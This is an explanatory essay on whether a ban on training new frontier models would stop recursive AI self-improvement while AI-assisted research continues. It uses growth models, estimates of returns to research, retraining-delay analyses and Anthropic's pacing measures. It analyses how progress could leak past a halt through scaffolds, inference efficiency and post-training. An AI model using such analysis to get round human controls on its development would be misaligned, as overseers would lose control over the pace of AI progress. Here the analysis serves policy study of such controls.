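# Does a Training Halt Break the Recursive Self-Improvement Loop If AI Research Continues?

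## How AI systems help build their successors, and what a training halt stops

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve their successors, which then go on to improve their own. The computer scientist I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s, predicting that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". The companies that make the most capable models now use them to help build the next ones, according to *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The process is still incomplete because people choose the goals and make the large decisions.

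In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the idea, while President Trump and some other technology leaders pushed back, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). A slowdown could take the form of a training halt, a ban or agreed stop on training new frontier models (the most capable of their time). People could still do research and use existing models, so AI systems already working on AI research would continue to do so.

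### One turn of the loop

It helps to follow a single made-up discovery, a better order in which to feed a model its training data, all the way round.

1. Researchers propose the idea. Some researchers are people and some are AI agents, which work through a task over many steps, using tools and checking their own results. An agent is a model plus a scaffold: the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model.
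2. Experiments test the idea. The team trains a few small models with the new ordering and a few without, then compares them. The chip time that goes into such tests is experiment compute.
3. A training run turns the ideas that worked into new weights, the numbers inside a model that fix what it can do unaided. Pretraining, the long first stage, sets the weights using an enormous body of data. Post-training then adjusts them, through fine-tuning on selected examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score.
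4. The company deploys the new model. From here on it is doing inference, which means running a trained model as opposed to training it.
5. The new model joins the research. It takes its predecessor's place inside the agents, and if it is a better researcher, the next round of ideas comes sooner or is better.

The fifth step makes AI development a loop. A carmaker also goes through something like the first four, but its new cars don't help design the next ones. Toner and colleagues report that AI companies commonly begin the fifth step before releasing a model, when their researchers start using it in their own work.

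All of this draws on one pool of chips. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers.

### How much of the research AI already does

Toner and colleagues divide the work between research engineers and research scientists. Engineers write the code for experiments, keep the runs from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design the experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas get computing power. AI first came into wide use in the engineering work. One workshop participant from a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models with reinforcement learning, far more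 than he could have built himself.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the fullest published figures. As of May 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that AI had multiplied their output by about four, which the company suspects is also somewhat high.

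On well-specified experiments the numbers are more striking. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 managed a speedup of about 3x in May 2025; Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to get to 4x. (The 52x depends on how much slack the starting code contains, so it says little about how much faster a real training run would go. The comparison between models, and with the person, is the informative part.)

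Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and the score measured how much of the performance gap a method closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

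There is only thin evidence that AI systems can choose well what to do next in research. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone off on an unproductive detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate copy of Claude that could see how the session ended preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's move 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, against 51% for the best model of the previous November. On another 127 moments, described in a footnote, the researcher's next move had been a strong one, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Much of the 64% is therefore due to how the cases were selected, though the improvement from one model to the next is harder to explain that way.

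Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced a single index of how much of the company's model research and development Claude does. ABC News reported that Claude was "leading" 26% of that work by August, up from zero in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Claude did at least large chunks under close direction in about 90% of the work, and worked with full autonomy in none of it. Some 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the time. The index deserves some caution because it relies on Claude's own ratings. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and that Claude models studied how staff carried them out and rated the degree of automation.

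OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The intern's performance is also uneven. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex inference-related coding tasks.

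So AI does much of the labour in steps one and two, while people still provide most of the direction. This already affects the speed of progress. The evaluation nonprofit METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Where researchers disagree

The people closest to this work disagree about how far it goes. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants repeatedly misunderstood one another because they pictured the process differently, and their report outlines four of these pictures.

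In the explosion scenario, AI takes over a growing share of the research, and a productivity boost of perhaps 20% becomes 10x, then 100x, then 1000x, because each generation of models can do work that the last one could not. In the fizzle scenario, automation grows in the same way, but research yields too little per unit of effort or computing to sustain the growth, and capabilities level off. The third scenario is based on Amdahl's law from computer science, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI cannot invent research programmes or run data centres, those tasks limit how fast research can go. In the fourth, which the report calls the expanding pie, progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do, so humans stay central to it.

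Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle in advance whether AI progress will plateau or explode. People who expect a plateau can always reply that the tasks AI has automated so far were the ones easiest to specify and check, while those who expect an explosion can treat each apparent bottleneck as a gap in tooling that will soon close.

The same split appears in the interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most of them from frontier companies and universities. They had invited 182 and found some of the 25 through personal networks, so the counts may not represent the field. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive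 self-improvement.

Beyond that, the researchers disagreed. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to remove. People in the companies said they had watched one confident objection after another fail, and that academic culture punishes talk of intelligence explosions. Sceptics answered that companies that depend on investors' money have reason to exaggerate.

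Much of the dispute is about research ideas. Fifteen participants distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they tended to expect having ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that nobody can recognise a paradigm-shifting idea in advance, which leaves little to train a model on. Two others thought the difficulty was validation, because a model can produce thousands of ideas and the skill lies in rejecting the bad ones. A company researcher expected models to acquire this skill, and argued that human time would stop being a constraint once they could evaluate and rank their own answers. Participants also raised physical limits, mentioning computing power in 11 interviews and data in five.

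These interviews are more than a year old, and some of the evidence has changed since. Participants who tracked progress by the length of task an AI could finish were starting from one or two hours of software work, but METR later found that Mythos Preview could manage at least 16 hours. That favours the company researchers' view of the pace of progress. It is weaker evidence about AI's ability to come up with ideas, since Anthropic still finds large gaps between Claude and its staff in choosing goals.

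### Methods, model and workforce

When people say that AI is progressing, they usually run together three things that a training halt would pull apart.

The known methods are all the algorithms, data recipes and code that a company could use to train a model. The trained model is the best set of weights anyone has produced. The running workforce is the human staff plus all the copies of the model doing research, each in its scaffold.

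Suppose the experiments show that the data-ordering trick gives the same ability for half the pretraining compute. The known methods have then improved, but the trained model has not, because its weights are unchanged. It also doesn't retain the discovery as a human colleague would. Toner and colleagues note that current systems can use only what was in their training data or what someone supplies for the task at hand, and have no way to build up skills over time. Someone can put a description of the trick in the prompt, and the model can then apply it in its work, but the model itself is no better trained. The company gets a better model when it next does a training run, and its workforce improves when it puts that model into its research agents.

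Ordinarily these delays are short enough to ignore. A training halt makes the first of them indefinite, because no new model can be trained with the methods already known. Research can keep adding to those methods for as long as it continues. A company can also change its AI workforce by running more copies of a frozen model (one still in use whose weights no longer change) or by improving the scaffold around each copy. But it cannot staff the research with the model that its latest methods would produce.

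### What "halt" can mean

People use the word for at least three different rules.

- No pretraining above a compute limit. Companies may not start a pretraining run that uses more than a set amount of computing. They may still post-train the models they have, so the weights of the AI researchers can still change.
- No training of any kind on frontier models. This rule adds post-training to the ban and freezes the most capable models in the strict sense. Companies may still train small models, for instance as experiments.
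- A stop to all capability research. Toner and colleagues count data collection, new algorithms, better hardware and new tools for models as AI research and development, so a stop that followed their definition would cover scaffolds as well as training.

The third rule ends the loop at step one if people obey it, so only the first two leave open whether a halt breaks the loop.

A pretraining limit would still allow reinforcement learning, which a ban on all frontier training would stop. Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code. An AI system needs both skills to do AI research, so a company under a pretraining limit could keep making its systems better at that research.

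The choice of measure matters for the same reason. Compute is attractive because outsiders might be able to check it. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, in a passage that Wheatley quotes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw pretrained model compresses text. A company would cross each limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A rule that used loss alone would therefore leave post-training unrestricted, much as a pretraining limit does.

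Researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues disagreed about whether red lines, thresholds that should trigger a large response from developers or governments, are a good idea. Some saw a general problem that applies here. "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it, one forecasting researcher said. A cap on pretraining compute is a very concrete rule, and the danger behind it is a loop with four steps besides pretraining.

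Any version of a halt would also need enforcement. Anthropic argues that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It also argues that companies in several countries would have to verify one another's compliance, even though training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. These difficulties affect whether a halt would hold, but not what AI researchers could achieve under a halt that everyone obeyed.

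## Why a frozen research workforce should not accelerate

Suppose every company obeys a ban on all frontier training. Researchers would keep the AI help they already have. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, which studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the recent speed-up there. A halt could break the loop because this help would stop improving.

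### The argument in steps

The argument is an inference from growth models of research, not a claim by any particular author. It uses a software level, which is how much AI can do with a fixed amount of computing and the best known methods.

1. The software level rises at a pace that depends on how much research the workforce does each month.
2. Improvements get harder to find, so each doubling of the software level takes more research than the doubling before it.
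3. Discoveries raise the workforce's monthly output only when a company trains a new model with them and puts that model to work.
4. A training halt rules out the new model.

The frozen workforce therefore does the same amount of research every month, but each doubling requires more research than the last, so the doublings take longer and longer even though discoveries continue.

Most inventions give research only a one-off boost. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, uses the example of the photocopier. The Xerox 914 of 1959 saved researchers trips to the library, and it must have helped Xerox's staff design the next photocopier. This was technically a feedback loop, but it ended almost at once because the boost did not repeat. A frozen model is a far better research tool than a photocopier, but if the argument is right, its boost is also one-off.

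The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which concerns the workforce's total output. This is a stricter condition than each AI researcher staying as able as before. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the difference with a toy model of the loop in which the AI researchers never get any better. Each one keeps writing one paper a month, and the papers only reduce the computing power each researcher needs, so the same chips can run more of them.

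In a simple model, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers. The first doubling therefore takes two months. If each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes three months and the third takes 4.5, so progress slows. If each later doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the second takes 1.5 months and the third a little over one. The doublings then keep getting faster, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite at month eight.

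If the workforce stays at one researcher under the second schedule, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, then 6.75. At month eight, when the growing workforce becomes infinite, the lone researcher is still working towards the third doubling. The papers are as useful as before, but they no longer add researchers to write the next ones.

### The growth model

The general version needs two quantities. R is cumulative research input, all the research anyone has done so far, on a scale where it equals 1 on the day of the halt. A is the software level, which also starts at 1. The model links them by

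A = R^r

where r is the returns to research: the number of times A doubles when R doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done quadruples the software level.

It remains to say how fast R grows. Let T be the time in which the workforce of the halt day would do as much research as everyone had done before it. In the closed loop, AI does all the research and every discovery passes straight into the AI researchers, so the workforce grows in step with A. With a frozen workforce, it stays as it was. Writing dR/dt for the research done per unit of time:

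- closed loop: dR/dt = A/T = R^r / T
- frozen workforce: dR/dt = 1/T

In the closed loop, r determines whether successive doublings of R get faster or slower. Each time R doubles, the next doubling requires twice as much research, and the workforce is 2^r times as large. If r is above 1, the workforce has more than doubled, so the next doubling takes less time than the last. These times shrink quickly enough for infinitely many doublings to fit into a finite period, which is what "runaway growth" means here. If r is below 1, the workforce has less than doubled, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential.

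With a frozen workforce, R grows linearly. After time t it equals 1 + t/T, so A equals (1 + t/T)^r. The proportional growth rate of A is r/(T + t), which falls from the first day for any positive r. A higher r means more total progress, but it can't make this growth rate rise over time.

(There is one wrinkle. If r is above 1, A gains slightly more each month in absolute terms, even with a frozen workforce. But software improvements are naturally proportions: a method that halves the cost of training does so whatever the cost was. And the proportional growth rate is what decides whether doublings get faster or slower.)

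All of this depends on the formula A = R^r, for which Forethought gives mostly indirect evidence. The prices of transistors and solar panels have fallen by a roughly constant proportion each time cumulative production doubled. Across the economy, exponential growth in research effort has gone with slower exponential growth in income per person. Eth and Davidson concede that some other relationship might fit better and could overturn their analysis. The frozen-workforce argument depends less on the formula than their argument for an explosion does. If steady research produced steady percentage gains, a frozen workforce would keep up its pace but still wouldn't accelerate. It would accelerate only if each discovery made the next proportional gain easier to find.

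### A worked example

The table gives the software level A, which starts at 1, for two values of r, one on each side of the threshold. T is 3 months in both cases.

| Month | r = 1.2, closed loop | r = 1.2, frozen | r = 0.8, closed loop | r = 0.8, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 21 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 244 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| 12 | about 15,600 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 3.6 |

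With r at 1.2, the closed loop diverges at month 15. Its first doubling takes 1.6 months, and each later doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before. The frozen workforce takes 2.3 months for its first doubling, and each later doubling takes 78% longer than the one before. With r at 0.8, neither workforce accelerates, and the frozen one is behind by a factor of about three at the end of the year.

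A workforce with T = 3 months is very productive. The model's results depend only on the ratio of t to T, so if T were a year, the figures for month 12 would apply after four years.

The frozen columns measure what methods are known, not what is in use. A figure of 6.9 means that a company has learned how to get 6.9 times as much out of its chips as on the day of the halt, but it could only do so if it were allowed to train a model. Until then, the old model still does the research. The closed-loop columns overstate the speed of progress because they are calculated as if a better model appears the moment someone makes a discovery, when retraining takes months.

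Growth that slows can still produce a lot of progress. In one of Forethought's examples, fully automated research starts with software doubling in a month. With r at 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days. With the same start and the same r, a frozen workforce's doublings would lengthen to 38 days, then 48, then 60, but it would still raise the software level about 70-fold in the first year. These are first-order gains, meaning discoveries that don't make the researchers any better at research. The argument is only that such gains don't compound, so they can still be large.

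### What the evidence says about r

Estimating r requires comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The best data come from computer vision. The research group Epoch measured how much the computing needed to train a vision system to a given standard had fallen, and used the number of researchers in the field as a stand-in for effort. Its median estimate of r is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought also reports Epoch's central estimates for less relevant areas: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle.

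Eth and Davidson think that such figures understate r for modern AI because they omit gains from fine-tuning and scaffolds and the value of entirely new abilities. Their best guess is therefore 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with no new hardware, since past researchers had more chips for experiments every year. That range includes values above and below the threshold, so the closed loop may or may not run away.

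In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from Epoch's 1.4 and make a series of adjustments to reach a median of 1.2, with a wider range of 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%.

- They double it to 2.8, because a company can use more efficient training to build a more capable model.
- They raise it to 4 for improvements after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and scaffolds.
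- They cut it to 3 because experiment compute would no longer grow.
- They cut it to 1.7 because part of the historical record reflects researchers finding easy improvements at each new scale of hardware.
- They cut it to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by 2030.

Several of these steps are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. Without the first doubling, the chain ends at about 0.6, well within the range where progress fizzles out. That doubling also assumes that someone trains the more capable model, which a halt would forbid.

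So we can't confidently tell from the evidence whether the ordinary loop would explode. A halt matters more if r is above 1, because there is then an explosion to prevent. But the narrower claim that a frozen workforce won't accelerate doesn't depend on whether r is above 1.

### The condition for acceleration

A more general model by nine economists and AI researchers leads to the same conclusion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people define it so differently. They ask when AI would show self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that its growth rate rises as its level rises, with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips.

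Their building block is the elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Two feedback loops matter in their baseline model. In the self-feedback loop, existing algorithms make it easier or harder to find new ones. In the core loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. The strength of the core loop is the product of its two elasticities, and acceleration sustains itself if

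self-feedback + (capabilities' response to algorithms × discovery's response to capabilities) > 1

Better algorithms raise a model's capabilities through training, so a training halt reduces the first factor in the brackets to zero. The core loop also drops to zero, and research could then accelerate only if self-feedback exceeded 1 on its own. Cunningham and colleagues report that estimates in industries from agriculture to semiconductors put self-feedback well below 1, and that studies of software and AI also find it too weak for that.

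This is consistent with an r above 1. If A = R^r and the workforce is fixed, the self-feedback elasticity is 1 − 1/r, which is below 1 for any finite r. It is 0.29 when r is 1.4 and 0.75 when r is 4. High returns to research make the closed loop explosive only because the loop adds a second term.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the loop is self-sustaining today, with no halt. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, and calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which comes to about 9% a point when spread over those 16 points. The economists think even this is probably too high,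 so by their estimates the loop is not self-sustaining today.

It falls short, but changing one assumption could erase the margin. Their calculation assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. They also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch that puts the figure at ten times a year for AI development as a whole. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% that they take as an upper estimate. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

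Later evidence suggests that the loop is getting stronger. Mowshowitz summarises METR's November findings at Anthropic as a pace 1.3 to 3 times the old one, with no sign of bottlenecks or steep diminishing returns that would stop it rising further. Outsiders can check only part of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative. Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. A doubled pace could also come from a large one-off boost. Evidence of self-sustaining acceleration would be a pace that kept rising without more staff or chips.

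### When some of the progress gets through

Some discoveries can make the researchers more productive without the banned training. They can lead to a better scaffold for the frozen model or cheaper inference, or be applied through whatever smaller training runs the rules allow. The assumption so far, that a halt rules out all such gains, is therefore too strict.

A simple way to allow for this is to add an applied share, f, to the growth model. It is purely an illustration, and nobody has measured it. It stands for the part of new software progress, on a logarithmic scale, that reaches the working AI researchers during the halt. If f is 0.3, a tenfold rise in the software level raises the workforce's output by 10^0.3, or about two times. Research then proceeds at

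dR/dt = R^(rf) / T

This is the frozen workforce when f is 0 and the closed loop when f is 1. For values in between, growth runs away only if r times f is greater than 1. The economists' condition has the same form, with the product of the two elasticities in the core loop in place of f.

For r = 1.2 and T = 3 months, the software level at month 12 comes out as follows.

| Applied share f | A at month 12 | Does growth run away? |
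|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | no |
| 0.3 | 10.8 | no |
| 0.5 | 17.6 | no |
| 0.7 | 41 | no |
| 0.9 | 325 | yes, at about month 37 |
| 1 | about 15,600 | yes, at month 15 |

The threshold here is f = 0.83, so a halt could leak quite badly and still prevent runaway growth. But even with a small leak, such as f = 0.3, the company ends the year knowing 50% more than it would with a perfectly frozen workforce.

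Once f is above zero, the uncertainty about r matters again. If r is 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, an f of 0.28 is enough for runaway growth. If r is 2, the threshold is 0.5. If r is below 1, no value of f is enough, because even the complete loop would not produce runaway growth. Someone who thinks returns to research are high therefore has reason to want a much tighter halt than someone who accepts the median estimate.

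In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues model one of these leaks formally. They separate training efficiency from inference efficiency and give inference its own feedback loop. More efficient inference lets the same chips run more AI labour, which finds ways to make inference more efficient still. This loop doesn't need a new model, so it would continue even if a halt cut the link from training methods to capabilities, and it could produce acceleration if it were strong enough by itself. It looks weak at present. When METR had agents search for ways to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found some cheaply, but progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars per run.

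### What the model leaves out

The toy model combines people and AI systems into one workforce and holds its size constant. In practice, a company could keep hiring during a halt. Staff numbers at frontier companies have recently doubled or tripled each year. If research input kept doubling annually, an r of 1.2 would multiply the software level by about 2.3 each year indefinitely. This steady growth would come from hiring, with no feedback from AI. Adding chips would have a similar effect if the company used them to run more copies of the frozen model. In the closed loop, the workforce can't grow fully in step with the software as long as some research tasks need a human, so the closed-loop figures are too high.

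The labour-only model also omits experiment compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that, with the chips for experiments held constant, doubling research labour yields only about 1.4 times as much research. This makes the closed loop less explosive. The constraint slows a frozen workforce less, because that workforce isn't growing anyway. A frozen workforce may even gain a little, because better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can test more ideas. That gain would be another small contribution to f.

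Software also can't improve without limit. Davidson and Houlden guess that it could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient after AI has fully automated AI research, and they assume that r falls to zero along the way. Progress in a real closed loop would therefore slow at some point instead of diverging at month 15. The frozen workforce in the example gains less than a factor of ten in a year, so such a distant limit would hardly affect it.

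The applied share, f, would also change over time, and it could rise or fall. If a few obvious improvements to the scaffold account for most of the discoveries that can be applied during a halt, f would start high and drop as researchers used them up. But f could also rise, because researchers choose what to work on. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that people or AI systems facing a long-term limit on computing might develop algorithms that make better use of small training runs, which hardly anyone has had reason to look for while computing was growing so fast. Under a halt, the most valuable discoveries in the short run would be those a company could apply without the banned training, and both the staff and the agents could look for them.

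## How much late or missing retraining slows progress in existing models

In the growth model so far, a discovery either improves the AI researchers immediately or makes no difference to them during the halt. In ordinary AI development, a discovery improves them after a delay, once a model trained with it joins the research. A halt lengthens that delay by weeks or years, so models of the ordinary delay are a sensible place to start.

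### Strong feedback and quick feedback

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, keeps the strength of the feedback apart from its delay. He measures strength with a reproduction number, a term that epidemiologists use for the average number of people each infected person infects:

reproduction number = gain × transmitted share ÷ hardening

The gain is how much a small improvement in the AI would raise research productivity if none of the effect were lost in evaluation, training and deployment. The transmitted share is the part of that rise that remains after those losses. Hardening is how quickly further progress gets harder as the AI improves. If the reproduction number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect of an improvement fades from cycle to cycle.

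The delay doesn't appear in this formula, so a longer wait for retraining can't turn a self-amplifying loop into one that fades, but it does limit how fast the loop grows. In Burtsev's model, however fast the research goes, a small advantage in capability can multiply by at most the reproduction number during each delay. This means its growth rate is at most ln(reproduction number) ÷ delay.

The table shows how long such an advantage takes to double when the reproduction number is 2. The middle column gives the solution to Burtsev's equation for a moderate pace of research, at which an advantage would shrink by 63% in a year if there were no feedback. The last column gives the limit for infinitely fast research.

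| Delay | Doubling time, moderate research pace | Shortest possible doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | no limit |
| 6 months | 16 months | 6 months |
| 2 years | 2.9 years | 2 years |
| 5 years | 5.9 years | 5 years |

The advantage grows in every row, even with a five-year delay. But if the halt never ends, no improvement ever produces a better researcher, so the feedback term drops out of the equation and the advantage shrinks, however high the reproduction number was before.

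A real halt presumably ends at some point, and this makes it a delay of an odd kind. A discovery from the first week of a three-year halt waits three years for the next training run, while one from the last week waits hardly longer than usual. (One could instead describe the halt as cutting the transmitted share to zero. The result is the same while the halt lasts, but it would imply that the company loses the discoveries for good, when it actually keeps its notes and code.)

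A delay also doesn't guarantee that the next large advance will take at least as long. Burtsev sets the delay at half a year in his main scenarios. In the fastest of them, AI reaches a threshold that stands for broad competence after 4.5 years and a much higher one only 0.45 years later. That interval is shorter than the delay, so AI's contribution to research during it came entirely from abilities it had before the first threshold. Burtsev chose the numbers to show how the model can behave and had no direct estimates for most of them. Still, the scenario illustrates how much an AI research workforce can do before its next upgrade if it is already good enough.

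### Two estimates of what retraining costs

Tom Davidson examined whether retraining would block accelerating software progress in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presents as a rough research note. He assumes that AI does all AI research and that software progress would accelerate if every discovery took effect at once. He then uses two methods to estimate whether training each generation from scratch would prevent that acceleration, or at least slow it a lot, and they give rather different answers.

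The theoretical analysis starts by counting how many times software must double in efficiency before the pace of software progress doubles. Without retraining, Davidson's rough estimate is five, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten. (In the growth model, five corresponds to an r of 1.25.)

He then splits development into two steps, with the company first improving its software and then retraining its AI. To double the pace of the cycle, it has to halve the time each step takes. Five doublings in efficiency halve the research time. The company uses a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute in half the time. If a cycle originally took a year of research and three months of training, it would now take six months of research and six weeks of training.

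So the pace doubles after every six software doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining has a larger effect if progress would otherwise have been explosive. If one software doubling would have doubled the pace without retraining, it takes two with retraining. Davidson adds that these estimates assume companies can run enough of the training in parallel, and that retraining could slow an explosion much more if they can't.

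Davidson's other method is a spreadsheet model that begins just after a 100-day training run has produced an AI able to do all AI research. At that point, software would double in 35 days even if the amount of AI labour stayed fixed, about ten times as fast as when he wrote.

In the version without retraining, the company puts all the compute that the finished training run had used into research, and each better algorithm immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. In the version with retraining, half the compute goes into research and half into further training of the same AI. The researchers' productivity then rises in step with their total effective training, which is training compute weighted by the efficiency of the methods in use at the time.

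The original 100-day run makes this total slow to move. With half the chips and no better methods, the company would need another 200 days just to double it. After 60 days the methods are four times as efficient, but the total has grown only 1.6-fold. It reaches 2.5 times its starting value after 100 days and 13 times after 200. (Those figures are from Davidson's table. His text says a hundredfold after 200 days, which doesn't match.)

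The next table gives the number of months until software efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day first run | Retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

With a 100-day first run, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long (16 months instead of 5 in the middle row), a far bigger slowdown than 20%. Part of the slowdown probably comes from dividing the chips, since the version with retraining has only half as much compute for research.

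Davidson attributes the mismatch to timing. The theoretical analysis assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as software progress speeds up, so by the time progress is ten times as fast, the runs are already short and cause little delay. The spreadsheet instead starts with a 100-day run when software is doubling about every month. When Davidson shortens the first run to 30 days, the slowdown falls from about threefold to about twofold, which fits his explanation.

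Which analysis is more accurate therefore depends on whether automation arrives gradually or suddenly. So far it looks gradual, as METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, far short of a tenfold increase. But the theoretical analysis holds only if companies also use some of their efficiency gains to finish sooner rather than to build a more capable model, and competition might push them either way.

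Both analyses leave out improvements that need no retraining from scratch, such as more efficient inference and other enhancements to a finished model. Davidson says these could allow a very fast explosion if they are large enough. His version without retraining fairly describes better prompts, better use of tools and perhaps fine-tuning. If some of the gains arrive that way, the time to runaway growth in the middle row would be between 5 and 16 months. The omission is minor for an ordinary explosion but serious for a training halt, which might still allow these improvements.

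### A halt in Davidson's spreadsheet

The fixed-labour figure already applies to a strict halt. If training stops, the researchers' total effective training stays at its first-day level, and so does their productivity. Software then takes 35 days to double once. With an r of 1.5, which matches the middle row, the next doubling takes 56 days and the one after that takes 88.

At month 16, when the loop with retraining runs away, the company under a halt would know methods about 28 times as efficient as those it started with. Doubling that efficiency again would take more than ten months. The company could shorten that time somewhat by moving its training chips to research.

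Longer training runs delay better AI researchers but still produce them, so the loop in Davidson's spreadsheet runs away in every case he tried. Under a halt, no better researchers arrive until someone lifts it.

### Anthropic's six weeks

In a small real example, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks, while its research continued. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that no safety or security incident prompted the decision, and that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. Anthropic used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

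This falls far short of a general training halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely.

Anthropic has also adopted a waiting period, which delays a different step of the loop. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that safety and security staff may use the model during this time, and that Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

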